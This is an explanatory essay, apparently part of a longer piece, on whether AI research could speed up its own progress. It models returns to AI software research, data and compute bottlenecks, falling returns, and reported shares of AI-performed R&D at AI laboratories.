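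Data could also be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the internet will probably not supply new text fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's pace. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. In biology, they may have to wait for results from living cells or patients, which are slower and noisier. A low β for software would not help much there if most of the time were spent waiting.

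### Whether software returns will fall

The returns to AI software could also drop towards those of older fields as the easy improvements run out. Tadepalli gives examples of gains that developers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Some parts of the software also have a ceiling. A program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, can get at most twice as fast.

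Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a temporary burst of growth. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. While that process is improving, progress may be fast and the measured β low. Once it needs almost no computing, further improvements to it barely raise overall efficiency, and β for the whole system rises steeply.

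A gradual rise in β would also limit an acceleration. Suppose λ is 1 and β starts at 0.7, then rises by 0.1 each time efficiency doubles. Growth speeds up for only three doublings, to about 1.5 times its original rate, and then slows. If β instead rises by 0.02 per doubling, growth speeds up for fifteen doublings and peaks at about five times its original rate. A large acceleration therefore requires r to stay above 1 for a while, not just to be above 1 today.

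Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. The record of older fields doesn't clearly support an early fall. Engineers kept improving chips for decades with a β that stayed low, and the central estimate of r for linear programming, a much older kind of software than language models, is about 1. The US economy's much lower r of 0.32 also partly reflects the units used. Returns to AI software will probably fall at some point, but there is no particular reason to expect them to settle at the economy's figure.

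### Measured speed-ups in AI laboratories

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote a few percent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% to 26% over the five months to August 2026.

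The second figure is the better guide, because writing code is only part of research. If we treat the 26% as a share of spending and apply Benjamin Jones's formula, AI that was infinitely productive at those tasks would make research at most about 1.8 times as fast. The true figure would be lower, because AI is not infinitely productive and the company also spends money on chips. But the share is rising quickly, so this limit could soon be out of date.

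Cunningham and colleagues use reported gains among AI engineers to estimate how AI capability affects research productivity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since the launch of coding agents, each extra point on the index has been associated with about 9% more research productivity. In their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point added at least 15%. They conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the effect of each point had been growing.

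The 15% threshold depends on r. If r is half the assumed value, the threshold rises to a little over 30%, and if r is about 60% higher than assumed, the threshold falls to 9%, which AI has already reached. Published estimates of r for AI span a wider range than this. The measured 9% is therefore hard to interpret without better estimates of β and λ, which the measurement can't provide.

A speed-up measures how much AI adds to research effort at today's level of technology, while β is how much more effort the next advance will need. Suppose AI triples effective effort in two fields, both with a λ of 1 but one with a β of 0.5 and the other with a β of 3. Both fields immediately progress three times as fast, so a survey of researchers in the first month would find no difference between them. If effort then stays the same until technology has doubled, the first field will be growing at 2.1 times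 its original rate and the second at 0.4 times.

Measurements over several years could reveal more, because the arrival of capable AI researchers may be the kind of sudden change that makes it possible to estimate λ and β separately. If progress jumps and then slows while effective effort stays high, β is large. If it doesn't slow, either β is small or something, such as better tools, is raising θ.

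Estimating the returns to AI research would require AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the computing that companies use to run AI researchers. Estimates of the rate of improvement in recent AI software range from threefold to tenfold a year. If research staff grew 2.4-fold a year and effort is measured by staff alone, the returns to research, r, are about 1.3 at the lower rate and 2.7 at the higher one. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency improvement exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs to the model combined.
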